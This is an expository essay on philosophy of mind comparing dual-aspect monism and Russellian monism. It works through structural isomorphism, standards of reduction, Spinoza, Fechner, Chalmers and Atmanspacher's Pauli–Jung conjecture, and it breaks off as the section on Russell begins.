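# Russellian monism and dual-aspect monism: can mental and physical descriptions share a structure without either reducing to the other?

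## What structure, isomorphism and reduction mean

Dual-aspect monism and Russellian monism are theories of how conscious experience and the physical world are related. Both hold that there is only one reality, and that mental and physical facts correspond systematically. Both also deny that mental facts can be derived from a physical description, or physical facts from a description of experience. Dual-aspect monists take mind and matter to be two aspects of a single underlying reality. Russellian monists, named after Bertrand Russell, hold that physics describes only the structure of matter, and that the properties beneath that structure (quiddities) also help make up consciousness. The main rival of both theories is structuralism about consciousness, which holds that an experience has no character beyond its place in a structure.

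For example, a psychologist shows someone a few hundred pairs of colour patches, asks how alike the patches in each pair look, and uses the answers to draw a map that places more similar colours closer together. Philosophers call this map a quality space. A neuroscientist then records the same person's brain activity for each patch and draws a second map, in which distance represents how much the patterns of firing differ. Suppose the two maps match, so that each point on one corresponds to a point on the other and the distances between points are the same.

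The match would not settle whether seeing red is the brain state at the matching point or merely goes along with it. It also would not settle whether someone who had studied the second map for years, but had never seen a colour, could work out from it what red looks like, or whether a quite different set of experiences could have occupied the same points at the same distances. Keeping these questions separate takes some exact vocabulary.

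### Structures and matchings

In mathematics, a structure is a set of elements together with the relations among them. Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, writes it as S = (U, R₁, …, Rₘ), where U is the set of elements and each R is a relation on U. Here, a relation between two elements is the set of ordered pairs that satisfy it. Philosophers often use "structure" to mean only the relations. Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, objects that this cannot be strictly right, because one cannot specify a relation without specifying what it relates.

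One example uses three colour experiences, red, orange and yellow, with looking close as the only relation between them. Red looks close to orange, and orange looks close to yellow, but red does not look close to yellow. The example also uses three brain states, a, b and c, with similarity of firing as the relation. State a fires much like b, and b much like c, but a does not fire much like c. The experiences can be paired one-to-one with the brain states in six ways, three of which are shown below.

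| Pairing | Partners of red and orange (close) | Partners of orange and yellow (close) | Partners of red and yellow (not close) | Relation preserved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red–a, orange–b, yellow–c | a and b: similar | b and c: similar | a and c: not similar | yes |
| red–c, orange–b, yellow–a | c and b: similar | b and a: similar | c and a: not similar | yes |
| red–b, orange–a, yellow–c | b and a: similar | a and c: not similar | b and c: similar | no |

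An isomorphism is a pairing like those in the top two rows. It is one-to-one, leaves nothing unpaired on either side, and matches colours so that two look close exactly when their partners fire alike. In Votsis's notation, it is a one-to-one function f from U onto a second set U′ such that x₁, …, xₙ satisfy a relation Rᵢ if and only if f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) satisfy the corresponding relation Rᵢ′. The bottom row fails because orange and yellow look close while their partners, a and c, fire differently. The three pairings missing from the table also fail, because orange is the only colour close to both of the others and so its partner has to be b.

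A homomorphism is looser than an isomorphism. It carries relations over from one structure to another but may send several elements to the same one. If red and yellow both go to a, and orange goes to b, colours that look close still have partners that fire alike, but the difference between red and yellow is lost.

An automorphism is a rearrangement of a structure's elements that preserves all its relations. Swapping red and yellow while leaving orange in place is an automorphism, because orange is still close to both, and red and yellow are still not close to each other. This is why two rows of the table succeed rather than one. If we add a second relation, looking lighter than, with yellow lighter than orange and orange lighter than red, the swap is no longer an automorphism because it reverses the order of lightness. The only automorphism left is the trivial one, which moves nothing. Kleiner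 uses this as the test of whether a structure can single out its elements, since every element has a place that no other element shares only if the structure has no automorphism but the trivial one.

The brain has far more elements and far richer relations than experience has, so an isomorphism between experience and the brain means, as Kleiner points out, an isomorphism between experience and some part of the brain's structure. Researchers must also measure both structures before they can ask whether the two match. If they have measured only one, they can define the relations on the other so that any pairing preserves structure. In the colour case, the neuroscientist therefore needs a way of measuring distance between firing patterns that does not rely on the similarity ratings. The ratings themselves depend on a method. According to Kleiner, nobody experiences colours as forming a space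 with distances in it, and a different procedure for turning judgements into distances may yield a different space for the same experiences.

Two structures can also be isomorphic when their relations are of different kinds. Votsis quotes an illustration from the mathematician M. H. A. Newman, who in 1928 imagined a random collection of people, some of whom know one another. If we draw a dot for each person and join two dots with a line whenever the two people know each other, the drawing and the group are isomorphic, although knowing someone and being joined by a line have nothing else in common. The drawing and the group share an abstract structure, which Votsis defines as the class of all structures isomorphic to a given one.

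### Four standards of reduction

Reducing one thing to another means, roughly, showing that the first is nothing over and above the second. The phrase "nothing over and above" goes back to the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, and others have made it precise in several conflicting ways. Four of them matter here, and the standard example of pain and the firing of C-fibres (a kind of nerve fibre) will illustrate each.

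- **Linking laws.** Ernest Nagel held that one theory reduces to another when its laws follow logically from the other theory together with "bridge laws" that connect the two vocabularies. For pain, such a law might state that a person is in pain if and only if that person's C-fibres are firing.
- **Identity.** A property reduces to another only if it is the same property, as a lightning flash is an electrical discharge. Pain would then not accompany the firing of C-fibres but be that firing.
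- **Grounding.** One thing grounds another when it necessitates the other and the other exists in virtue of it. Pain would be real, and perhaps distinct from the firing, but there would be pain because of the firing and not the other way round.
- **A priori derivation.** Someone who knew all the physical truths, and who had the concept of pain, could in principle work out by reasoning alone who is in pain and when.

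The standards for reduction are not equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* describes a long dispute over how strong Nagel's bridge laws have to be. Some philosophers read them as identities and others as mere correlations, which even a dualist, who holds that mind and body are distinct, can accept. Identity also differs from grounding because it is symmetric. If pain is C-fibre firing, then C-fibre firing is pain, but if C-fibre firing grounds pain, then pain does not ground C-fibre firing. Philosophers who hold that reduction involves identity but runs in only one direction have to explain where the direction comes from. One proposal is that it comes from the concepts we use to pick out the thing in question.

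Derivation by reasoning alone is in one respect the most demanding of the four. In *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, Chalmers and Jackson (2001) let P stand for all the truths of a completed microphysics. P alone does not exclude extra things such as angels, so they add a clause that the world contains nothing beyond what P requires. They also add a "you are here" marker, because readers cannot work out from an objective description of the universe which planet they are on. They argue that one could derive ordinary truths about water or life from all this together with the truths about experience. This requires no definition of "water" in terms of particles, because a person who has the concept can tell that clusters of H₂O molecules are water after learning how they behave and where they are. Chalmers and Jackson leave open whether the truths about experience would themselves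 follow from the physical ones, but they hold that if they do not, reductive explanation of experience fails. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker, to whom they were replying, deny that reductive explanation needs such a derivation, on the ground that science reduced water to H₂O without one.

### Intrinsic properties, relative and absolute

An intrinsic property is one that a thing has in itself, not through its relations to other things. Mass is the usual example. Weight is usually given as a contrast, because a stone's weight depends on the planet it is on. Being an uncle and being six metres from a tree are also not intrinsic. The philosopher David Lewis proposed a test based on perfect duplicates, which share all their intrinsic properties however much their surroundings differ.

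Some intrinsic properties are relational, although many writers treat relational properties as the ones that are not intrinsic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) gives the example of having longer legs than arms. This property consists in a relation between parts of one person, so a duplicate of that person would have it too. This is an important complication for the two monisms, because a property such as shape, which is both intrinsic and thoroughly physical, looks like a counterexample to the claim that physics describes only relations.

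The philosopher Derk Pereboom divides intrinsic properties into two kinds. A ball's roundness is intrinsic, since it involves nothing outside the ball. But the ball is round because every part of its surface is the same distance from its centre, and distance is a relation. Pereboom calls a property like this relatively (or comparatively) intrinsic, because it is intrinsic but grounded in relations among the thing's parts. A property is absolutely intrinsic when it is intrinsic and not grounded in such relations.

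One might object that the parts of the ball have shapes and sizes of their own, which ground the relations among them. Pereboom (2010), in *Structuralism, Anti-Structuralism and Objectivity*, answers with an argument he finds in Leibniz. If matter is nothing but extension in space, as Descartes thought, then the extension of each part consists in relations among smaller parts, and so on without end, so further analysis finds only more relations. But a thing can have an absolutely intrinsic property even if there is no lowest level, and there may be none. Suppose that the force a sphere exerts derives from the forces its parts exert, theirs from the forces of their own parts, and so on forever. Things at every level would have force intrinsically, and their force would never reduce to relations. On Pereboom's definition, force would then be absolutely intrinsic to the sphere. Kant thought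 otherwise because he took force itself to be a relation.

Pereboom has worded the definition differently over the years, in terms of reduction, grounding and necessitation. Mendelow compares these versions in *Russellian Monism and Ignorance of Non-structural Properties* and points out an odd case that arises under them. If a sphere had no parts, its roundness could not be grounded in relations among parts, so it would be absolutely intrinsic. A billiard ball's roundness is grounded in such relations, so it is not absolutely intrinsic, even though the shape is the same. "Absolutely intrinsic" therefore describes how a thing comes to have a property. It does not mean mental, hidden or unlike anything in physics, and a philosopher who thinks that such properties have to do with consciousness must argue for that separately.

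### Mary and the zombie world

A phenomenal property is what an experience is like for whoever has it, such as the felt redness of seeing red or the hurting of a pain. Much of the case against reducing such properties to physical ones rests on two thought experiments. Both are used to argue against physicalism, the view that everything is physical or necessitated by the physical.

Frank Jackson published the first in 1982. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, learning about the world from a black-and-white screen. She knows everything a completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology could teach her about colour vision, including the causal role of every brain state. One day she leaves the room and sees something red. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* sets out Jackson's argument from this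 story roughly as follows.

1. If physicalism is true, Mary knows everything about human colour vision before she leaves the room.
2. When she leaves, she learns something new, namely what it is like to see colours.
3. What she learns includes truths, and not only skills or acquaintances.
4. So there are truths about colour vision that she did not know, and physicalism is false.

Jackson later changed his mind about Mary. In *Postscript on Qualia*, which bears directly on Russellian monism, he still took seriously the possibility that the physical sciences reveal mostly the causal and relational nature of the world and leave its intrinsic nature unknown. He hoped and believed that this was false, and he denied that the possibility could give anyone a reason to think that Mary learns something new about how things are.

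In 1996, David Chalmers described a zombie world that is physically identical to ours, particle for particle, but in which nobody is conscious. Its inhabitants walk, talk and complain of toothache, but there is nothing it is like to be them.

1. A zombie world is conceivable.
2. If it is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, then physical properties do not necessitate phenomenal ones, and physicalism is false.

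"Conceivable" here means conceivable to an ideal reasoner who, as Mendelow explains, is fully rational and fully informed about what the scenario involves. Being able to picture something is not enough. A person with no mathematics may seem to conceive that Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes) is false, but that shows nothing about whether it could be false. The argument works equally well with a milder scenario, such as a world physically like this one in which people have different experiences, with red and green exchanged.

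In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, Chalmers describes both arguments as moving from an epistemic gap to an ontological one. They begin with what someone could know or conceive and end with a claim about what exists. Their opening premises concern a priori derivation, one of the four standards. Mary cannot derive the look of red from the physical truths, and no reasoning from those truths rules out zombies. Their conclusions concern grounding and identity. If the physical facts could obtain without the experiences, they neither ground the experiences nor are identical with them. Critics who grant that the derivation fails usually dispute the inference from that failure to the ontological conclusion.

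### Correspondence, shared structure and irreducibility

The two maps of colour invite three different claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

One is that the mental and physical descriptions correspond one to one, so that a given experience occurs when, and only when, its matching brain state occurs. This claim is about which items go together, not how the items within each description relate to one another. If a, b and c in the earlier example all fired much alike, each colour could still have its own brain state, without exception. But the structures would differ. None of the six pairings would preserve closeness, because red and yellow do not look close, while any two of the brain states would be similar.

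A claim of shared structure is a claim about relations. An isomorphism pairs the elements of two domains one to one, but the pairing is mathematical and does not imply that paired elements occur together. In Newman's example, a group of acquaintances shares a structure with dots joined by lines on paper, yet two of the people can fall out without any line disappearing. If "shared structure" requires only a homomorphism, the pairing need not be one-to-one, since several experiences could have the same physical partner.

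A third claim is that neither description reduces to the other. It has no definite content until one specifies a standard of reduction, and philosophers who agree entirely about the two descriptions and how they correspond can still disagree about it. Someone who identifies each colour experience with a brain state will expect a flawless match, since on that view both descriptions are of the same things. A dualist who believes that mind and body run in parallel may expect the same match. Whether a lawful, structure-preserving correspondence already amounts to a reduction is itself disputed. A failure of correspondence would not prove irreducibility either. Pain may have one neural basis in humans and another in octopuses, so that pain in general has no single physical counterpart, but philosophers such as David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim have replied that one can still reduce human pain to the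 first basis and octopus pain to the second.

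## Dual-aspect monism: one reality described in two ways

Dual-aspect monists hold that experiences and brain states match because mental and physical descriptions are of one reality. They also hold that neither description follows from the other, because each uses concepts that the other lacks. In this way they try to avoid both the dualist's problem of explaining why two separate things match and the physicalist's problem of explaining how experience could follow from a description that doesn't mention it.

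### Spinoza's parallelism

The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza gave the view its classic form in his *Ethics* (1677). Its central claim is that there is only one substance, which Spinoza calls God or nature. He defines a substance as something that exists in itself and that we can conceive without the concept of anything else. The one substance has infinitely many attributes, which are what an intellect perceives as making up its essence, but human beings know only two of them, thought and extension (the taking up of space). Particular bodies and particular ideas are "modes", or ways in which the substance exists under an attribute.

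According to Proposition 7 of Part II, ideas have the same order and connection as things. The proof rests on an earlier axiom that knowledge of an effect depends on knowledge of its cause. If a spark causes a fire, then the idea of the fire depends on the idea of the spark. In structural terms, the elements are modes, the relation is causal dependence, and mapping each thing to its idea preserves that relation. This establishes only a homomorphism, and Spinoza needs two further claims to get a perfect match. He argues that God has an idea of everything that exists, and he adds in a note that a mode of extension and the idea of it are "one and the same thing, though expressed in two ways". A circle in nature and the idea of that circle in God are one thing under two attributes. If so, the order of ideas cannot differ from the order of things.

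In Proposition 6, Spinoza argues that God produces ideas only as a thinking thing and bodies only as an extended thing. We conceive each attribute through itself alone, so the concept of a thought involves the attribute of thought and not extension. But by the same axiom, if a body caused a thought, nobody could understand the thought without bringing in extension. Spinoza concludes that as long as we consider things as modes of thinking, we must explain the whole of nature through thought alone, and as long as we consider them as bodies, through extension alone.

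Spinoza concludes in Proposition 2 of Part III of the *Ethics* that the body cannot make the mind think and the mind cannot make the body move. Suppose a woman sees a friend across the street and waves. A physiologist can trace the wave back through muscles, motor nerves and brain to the light entering her eyes. Someone who knows her can trace it back through her decision to her wish to greet her friend and her recognition of him. On Spinoza's view, both accounts are complete and follow the same order, and neither includes causes from the other, so the decision does not move the arm. He holds that the decision and the state of the body are one thing, which we call a decision when we explain it through thought and a bodily state when we deduce it from the laws of motion.

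Together, the three propositions give correspondence without reduction. Proposition 7 supplies the correspondence, and Proposition 6 implies that truths about thought cannot be derived from truths about extension. Proposition 6 also rules out grounding, since under it we cannot say that there is a pain because certain nerves are firing. Spinoza does accept identity, but identity is symmetric, so it gives neither thought nor extension priority. Whether such an identity is itself a reduction depends on whether the two aspects are real properties or only two ways of describing the same thing.

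Spinoza denied that minds move bodies, and he knew his readers would find this strange. They would object that no body could build a temple without a mind to guide it. He replied that nobody had yet found out what a body can do by the laws of its own nature, and that sleepwalkers do things they would not dare to do awake. Readers would also object that the body lies inert when the mind is unfit to think. But the mind is equally dormant when the body sleeps, so experience shows that the two go together, not that either acts on the other. This is a good reply, and modern findings about the brain leave it largely intact, because Spinoza would predict correlations between mental and neural events.

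His proof is more vulnerable. People seem to know a great deal about fires without knowing what lit them, and anyone who therefore rejects the axiom about causes has no reason to accept Propositions 6 and 7. The correspondence is also total, so Spinoza accepts that nothing can happen in a person's body without that person's mind perceiving it. Nobody notices their spleen filtering blood, so "perceive" must include having ideas we are not conscious of. A match between bodies and ideas of that kind does not establish a match between brains and experiences. The order that Spinoza's ideas share with things is causal, so his parallelism does not imply that two colours that look alike have similar counterparts in the brain.

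### Fechner's law

The German physicist and philosopher Gustav Theodor Fechner (1801–1887) wanted to measure the correspondence between mind and body. He compared them to the two sides of a circle. Someone inside sees only the concave side, someone outside sees only the convex side, and there is no place from which to see both. Similarly, Fechner thought, a single process appears as experience to the person who undergoes it and as a bodily process to everyone else. If so, some law should connect the two appearances. Fechner called the search for this law psychophysics, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) quotes his description of its goal as an "exact theory of the functionally dependent relations" between the physical and psychological worlds.

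In *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860), Fechner divided psychophysics into two parts. Outer psychophysics relates sensations to stimuli, such as weights, lights and sounds. Inner psychophysics relates sensations to the bodily processes that directly underlie them. The double-aspect claim belongs to inner psychophysics, because an external stimulus such as a lamp is not the physical aspect of anyone's experience. But Fechner could not observe processes in the brain, so he began with stimuli.

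The physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber had found that whether people notice a change in a stimulus depends on its proportion to the stimulus they started with. If someone can just tell 100 grams from 102, then the same person can just tell 200 grams from 204. Fechner took this to mean that equal relative increases in a stimulus produce equal increases in sensation. He added a mathematical assumption, that very small changes in sensation are proportional to the changes in stimulus that produce them. If β is the strength of the stimulus, γ the strength of the sensation and K a constant, the two assumptions together give

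dγ = K · dβ/β.

Adding up the small increases, starting from the threshold b at which the sensation first appears, gives

γ = k · log(β/b),

where k is another constant. The strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. The table, based on Fechner's own figures, expresses the stimulus as a multiple of the threshold and sets k to 1.

| Change in stimulus | Amount added | Sensation before | Sensation after | Rise in sensation |
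|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 11 | 1 | 1.0000 | 1.0414 | 0.0414 |
| 100 to 110 | 10 | 2.0000 | 2.0414 | 0.0414 |
| 1000 to 1100 | 100 | 3.0000 | 3.0414 | 0.0414 |
| 1000 to 1010 | 10 | 3.0000 | 3.0043 | 0.0043 |

The mapping preserves order, because a stronger stimulus always goes with a stronger sensation. It also turns equal ratios into equal differences, as the top three rows show, but it does not preserve distance. Adding 10 units to a stimulus of 100 raises the sensation almost ten times as much as adding 10 units to a stimulus of 1000. Whether the law is an isomorphism therefore depends on which relations we choose to match. The law also leaves out what the sensation is like, since loudness and brightness could both obey the formula with only the constants differing.

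Fechner's derivation assumes that sensations have sizes we can add. In *My own viewpoint on mental measurement* (1887), his last statement on the subject, he maintained that all measurement, including that of length, rests on adding magnitudes that people judge to be equal. Critics doubted that a barely noticeable step between two loud sounds feels as large as one between two quiet sounds. In the 1950s the psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people to assign numbers directly to the strength of their sensations, and obtained a power law instead of a logarithmic one. Under both laws, a stronger stimulus produces a stronger sensation, so the order of sensations is much better established than the distances between them.

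Fechner expected his law to hold without exception in inner psychophysics. Where it failed for stimuli, he suspected that the stimulus had not produced a proportional amount of energy in the nervous system. He admitted that these were only opinions and expectations, which later work would have to verify. His view places the logarithm between the brain process and the sensation. Someone could equally place it between the stimulus and the brain, making sensation directly proportional to nervous activity. Experiments on stimuli and judgements alone could not settle which view was right. Psychologists adopted Fechner's methods but largely dropped the question. Robinson (2010) observes in *Fechner's "Inner Psychophysics"* that most of them know only the outer part of his programme.

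### Chalmers and the two aspects of information

David Chalmers revived the double-aspect idea in a different form. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), he argues that physical accounts are good at explaining structures and functions, but that one can derive only more structure and dynamics from structure and dynamics. An account of how the visual system tells colours apart may explain why orange looks closer to red than green does, but it takes for granted that colours look like anything at all. Chalmers concludes that a theory of consciousness should treat experience as fundamental. He compares this with the nineteenth century, when physicists could not explain electromagnetism in mechanical terms and added electric charge to the basic features of the world. A theory of consciousness would then need laws connecting experience with physical processes.

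One of the laws Chalmers proposes is the principle of structural coherence, which holds that the structure of experience mirrors the structure of awareness. By "awareness" he means the information that the brain's central systems can use directly in controlling behaviour. For example, if two shades look similar to a person, the information that person can act on and talk about is similar too, and it differs correspondingly if the shades look different. Experiments on similarity depend on something like this principle. *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (Kleiner, 2019) quotes Chalmers's argument that people have no trouble discussing the relations between their experiences, even if they cannot put the intrinsic quality of an experience into words.

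Chalmers regards structural coherence as a high-level regularity and looks for something more basic behind it. His candidate is information, an idea he develops further in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). An information space is a set of possible states that differ from one another in definite ways. A light switch realises a space of two states, because each position has a different effect on the lamp. Experience can realise information spaces too. The colours a person with normal vision sees vary along three dimensions, and so does the coding of colour in the visual system. Chalmers proposes a double-aspect principle, on which the same information space is realised physically in the brain and phenomenally in experience. This would explain why structural coherence holds. The principle goes further than Spinoza's parallelism, because the two sides share relations of similarity and difference as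 well as an order of causes.

Chalmers calls the principle "particularly speculative", and his case for treating experience as fundamental does not depend on it. He also describes his position as a variety of dualism, since it adds basic properties to those of physics. One difficulty for the principle is that information is everywhere. Even a thermostat carries information, because it has a few states that affect the heating. Either the thermostat has very simple experience, a possibility that Chalmers takes seriously, or only some information has a phenomenal aspect, and the theory needs a further law to specify which.

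Atmanspacher (2020), in *The Pauli–Jung Conjecture and Its Relatives*, notes that information in Chalmers's sense is purely syntactic, meaning that it concerns which states a system can distinguish, not what they mean. He also notes that an information space presupposes that something has already divided the possibilities into distinct states. He argues that if the basic states have both phenomenal and physical properties, the result is a form of panpsychism, the view that mentality is present throughout nature. He defends a version of dual-aspect monism in which the basic reality is neither mental nor physical.

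### Pauli, Jung and the undivided state

The physicist and philosopher Harald Atmanspacher builds on an exchange between Wolfgang Pauli, a founder of quantum mechanics, and the psychiatrist Carl Gustav Jung. Jung believed that patterns he called archetypes shape the images and themes that recur in people's minds. In January 1948 Pauli wrote to his colleague Markus Fierz that it would be wrong to define archetypes as contents of the psyche, and that they had to lie beyond the distinction between physical and psychic. They would appear in the mind as the images Jung studied and in matter as the laws of nature. Each law of nature should then have an inner counterpart, and vice versa. Atmanspacher calls this the Pauli–Jung conjecture. He and the philosopher of physics Dean Rickles developed it at length in their 2022 book, *Dual-Aspect Monism and the Deep Structure of Meaning*.

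Atmanspacher (2024), in *Psychophysical neutrality and its descendants*, distinguishes two ways in which a neutral reality could give rise to mind and matter. William James and Bertrand Russell held compositional versions, on which reality consists of many neutral elements that form a mind in one arrangement and a physical object in another. On a decompositional version, which Atmanspacher traces to Spinoza, the neutral reality is a whole, and mind and matter arise when it divides. If minds and bodies are arrangements of neutral elements, both reduce to those elements, although neither reduces to the other. Atmanspacher holds that on the decompositional version, mind and matter reduce neither to each other nor to the neutral whole.

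A sheet of paper torn in two illustrates the decompositional idea. The two edges fit each other exactly, yet neither edge shaped the other, and before the tear there were no edges. Atmanspacher's own model is quantum entanglement. Take two particles, each of which can have its spin up (↑) or down (↓). If each particle has a state of its own, the state of the pair is a product:

(a↑ + b↓)(c↑ + d↓) = ac ↑↑ + ad ↑↓ + bc ↓↑ + bd ↓↓.

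But two particles can also be in the joint state ↑↓ − ↓↑ (leaving out a constant factor). To write this as a product, we would need numbers that make ac and bd zero but not ad or bc. No such numbers exist, because if ac is zero, then a or c is zero, and so ad or bc is zero too. The pair therefore has a definite state, although neither particle has one of its own. When physicists measure both spins along the same direction, they always find them opposite.

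In 1964, the physicist John Bell showed how to test whether each particle carried its result from the start, like gloves from one pair packed into separate boxes. If the results were fixed in advance and neither measurement could affect the other, a certain combination of correlations, taken over four pairs of measurement settings, could not exceed 2. Quantum mechanics predicts values of up to 2√2, or about 2.83, and experiments have confirmed this prediction.

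Atmanspacher transfers this scheme to mind and matter. He supposes that the neutral reality has states ψ_PPN that are not products of a mental state and a physical state:

ψ_PPN ≠ ψ_M ⊗ ψ_P.

When someone has a conscious insight or observes a physical system, the neutral state decomposes into a mental state ψ_M and a physical state ψ_P. These correlate because they come from the same source, so neither needs to act on the other. The neutral state limits which pairs can arise but does not determine which one will. Atmanspacher adds that a conscious insight also changes the unconscious state it came from, much as a measurement disturbs the measured system.

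A common origin gives a reason to expect some correlation between mind and brain, but it does not imply that the two share their whole structure. Atmanspacher expects the correlation to be many-to-many. He cites Michael Anderson's meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies, which found that one mental task can activate different regions of the brain and that activity in one region can accompany different tasks. He expects only certain "key features" of the two descriptions to be isomorphic. His main example is that the order of some operations affects their results. In quantum physics, the order in which two quantities are measured can change the results, and in surveys, the order of two questions can change people's answers. This is a thin resemblance, because order also matters in ordinary activities such as putting on socks and shoes. Since the theory requires so little shared structure, most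 failures of correspondence would not refute it, and successes would give it little support.

Quantum correlations are statistical, and Atmanspacher thinks that statistics would leave out the felt quality of mental states. He proposes that meaning connects mind and matter instead, and he borrows a distinction from the logician Gottlob Frege. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have the same reference, Venus, but different senses, because they present it in different ways. For Atmanspacher, reference links a mental state to the physical thing it is about, and sense links both to the neutral state from which they come. Someone who has lost a close relative may find a chance event meaningful in relation to their grief. On this account, the person attributes that meaning to the event, but an archetypal pattern of grief limits what the event can mean to them.

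Reference, however, does not connect mental states to the brain activity that accompanies them. A thought about Venus refers to Venus, not to the neurons active while someone thinks it, and the experience of red is not about the accompanying pattern of firing. Atmanspacher allows that people do not experience ordinary correlations between mind and brain as especially meaningful, and treats them as a stable baseline. But these are the correlations that a theory of mind and matter most needs to explain, and for them the appeal to meaning adds little to the claim of a common origin.

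### How far the analogy goes

A physicist can write down the state of an entangled pair, prepare thousands of pairs in that state and count the results. The repetition matters because a single pair of results, one up and one down, does not reveal a correlation. Nobody knows how to specify a neutral state in this way or prepare it repeatedly. Atmanspacher concedes that knowledge of the neutral domain is marginal by comparison. He defends his use of quantum theory as a "pull-back metaphor", which explores an unfamiliar domain by analogy with one that is already well understood. He points out that the mathematics of dividing a whole into parts does not belong to physics alone.

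This is a fair answer to anyone who accuses Atmanspacher of passing off metaphysics as physics. Psychologists use the same mathematics to model judgement without supposing that the brain is a quantum device. But this shows only that using the formula is permissible. In physics, the case against results fixed in advance rests on measured values above 2. Atmanspacher offers no comparable measurement for mind and matter, so an ordinary common cause could still fix both the mental and the physical state.

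The account is also incomplete on the mental side. The physicists David Bohm and Basil Hiley proposed that an "implicate order", without space or time, underlies the familiar world. They described it by an abstract algebra and showed how to recover basic structures of quantum mechanics from elements of the algebra that equal their own squares. Atmanspacher regards this as an excellent example of how something neutral can manifest itself physically. He adds that nobody has worked out an equivalent for the mental, and that there is no conclusive idea yet of how neutral states manifest themselves at all. So the formal work supports only the physical aspect, the less puzzling of the two, and no existing version of the theory derives an experience such as the look of red from a neutral state.

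A defender can reply that if the mental does not reduce to the neutral, nobody should expect to derive the look of red from a neutral state. This reply is consistent, but it limits what the theory explains. Decompositional monism then explains why mental and physical states correlate, given that both exist, but not why the neutral reality has a mental aspect at all. Chalmers's theory has a similar limit because it takes experience as fundamental.

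The neutral reality is hard to describe except by what it lacks. It is neither mental nor physical, it is not in space or time, and ordinary causation does not apply to it. The German philosopher Friedrich Schelling, whom Atmanspacher counts among his predecessors, wrote in 1809 that the ground of mind and nature has no predicate except that of having none. A ground without predicates could not explain why a particular experience accompanies one brain state rather than another. Spinoza avoided this difficulty because thought and extension belong to the essence of his substance, which is therefore both thinking and extended.

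Atmanspacher answers that the neutral reality has to be undivided only with respect to the distinction between mental and physical. It may contain many other distinctions, which could be useful in explanations. He lists ten candidates for neutral structures, among them Plato's forms, mathematical objects, archetypes, works of music and the "affordances" of the psychologist James Gibson, which are the possibilities for perception and action that an environment offers an animal. The candidates have little in common. An affordance depends on an animal and its surroundings, whereas a mathematical object, if it exists at all, depends on neither. Even the interpretation of Jung is open to dispute, since Pylkkö, in *Jung's Psychoid Monism*, identifies Jung's neutral domain with instinctual experience, which sounds mental. The theory needs a positive account of one set of neutral structures, precise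 enough to show which mental and physical states go together. *Dual-aspect Monism* (Atmanspacher 2018) has an equivalent gap concerning symmetry. Physicists often explain how differences arise by describing how a symmetry breaks, but "we can only speculate" which symmetries the neutral domain has.

### Predictions and tests

Stable correlations between mind and brain cannot favour dual-aspect monism over physicalism or most forms of dualism, because those views predict them too. Atmanspacher and the psychologist Wolfgang Fach therefore looked at departures from these correlations and predicted two kinds of exceptional experience. In coincidence phenomena, mental and physical events that are normally unconnected seem to belong together, as when someone dreams of a friend and hears the next morning that the friend has died. In dissociation phenomena, a normal connection seems to break down,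 as in an out-of-body experience.

Researchers at the Institute for Frontier Areas of Psychology in Freiburg have collected about 3,000 reports of such experiences. Atmanspacher reports that a classification based on the conjecture fitted the samples better and more robustly than its alternatives, both for people who had sought help and for the general public. In a further study with the psychiatric clinic in Zurich, participants looked for meaningful objects in random patterns of pixels. Only those inclined towards coincidence phenomena saw objects that were not there at a significant rate. Atmanspacher calls this impressive support for the classification.

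It may well be a good classification of reports, but the questionnaires cover what an experience was like and, by design, not whether it was accurate. A physicalist can accept every result and conclude that people differ in how readily they see patterns. The pixel experiment even supports that explanation, because the pixels were random and so participants who saw objects in them had not detected an additional correlation between mind and matter.

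Another line of evidence comes from an experiment that Jung described in 1910. He read people a hundred words and timed how long they took to respond to each with the first word that came to mind. Ranked from longest to shortest and plotted on logarithmic scales, the response times fall roughly on a straight line. According to the Jungian analyst George Hogenson, the line is almost flat for healthy people and grows steeper with neuroticism. Atmanspacher takes the slope as a measure of archetypal activity in the neutral domain, and predicts that it rises with the intensity of a person's exceptional experiences. Researchers could test this prediction. If they confirmed it, however, they would have connected two psychological measurements, and a psychologist who thinks that troubling words slow people down could explain the slope without a neutral domain.

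The conjecture also implies that the more intense and meaningful an exceptional experience is, the harder it will be to reproduce. Atmanspacher concludes that an experience that recurs reliably in the laboratory cannot have been exceptional. This makes the theory hard to refute by experiment, because it predicts failed replications, and a successful one only means that the experience is reclassified as unexceptional. He replies that many events happen only once and nobody doubts them, and he suggests that scientists study how reproducibility varies with circumstances instead of demanding it everywhere. Such a study could refute the conjecture if someone specified in advance how steeply reproducibility should fall as intensity rises, but so far Atmanspacher has offered only a heuristic curve.

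## Russellian monism: intrinsic natures beneath the structure of physics

Dual-aspect monists find it hard to say anything positive about the reality that underlies mind and matter. Russellian monists look for that reality in the things physicists study. They argue that physics describes how particles such as electrons behave but not what they are like in themselves, and that these intrinsic natures help make up conscious experience. The idea comes from Bertrand Russell, although his own theory differs from most versions that philosophers now defend under his name.

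### Russell's two groupings

Russell began with the problem that physicists test their theories against what people perceive, but the theories do not mention perception. An astronomer can calculate when the moon will pass in front of the sun, but the calculation does not imply that anyone will see an eclipse. In *The Analysis of Matter*, Russell (1927) argued that "matter is less material, and mind less mental" than people suppose, and that both consist of brief occurrences he called events. He thought electrons, protons and points of space-time were complicated structures of events. A person's perceptions, or "percepts", are events too, and they occur inside the person's head.

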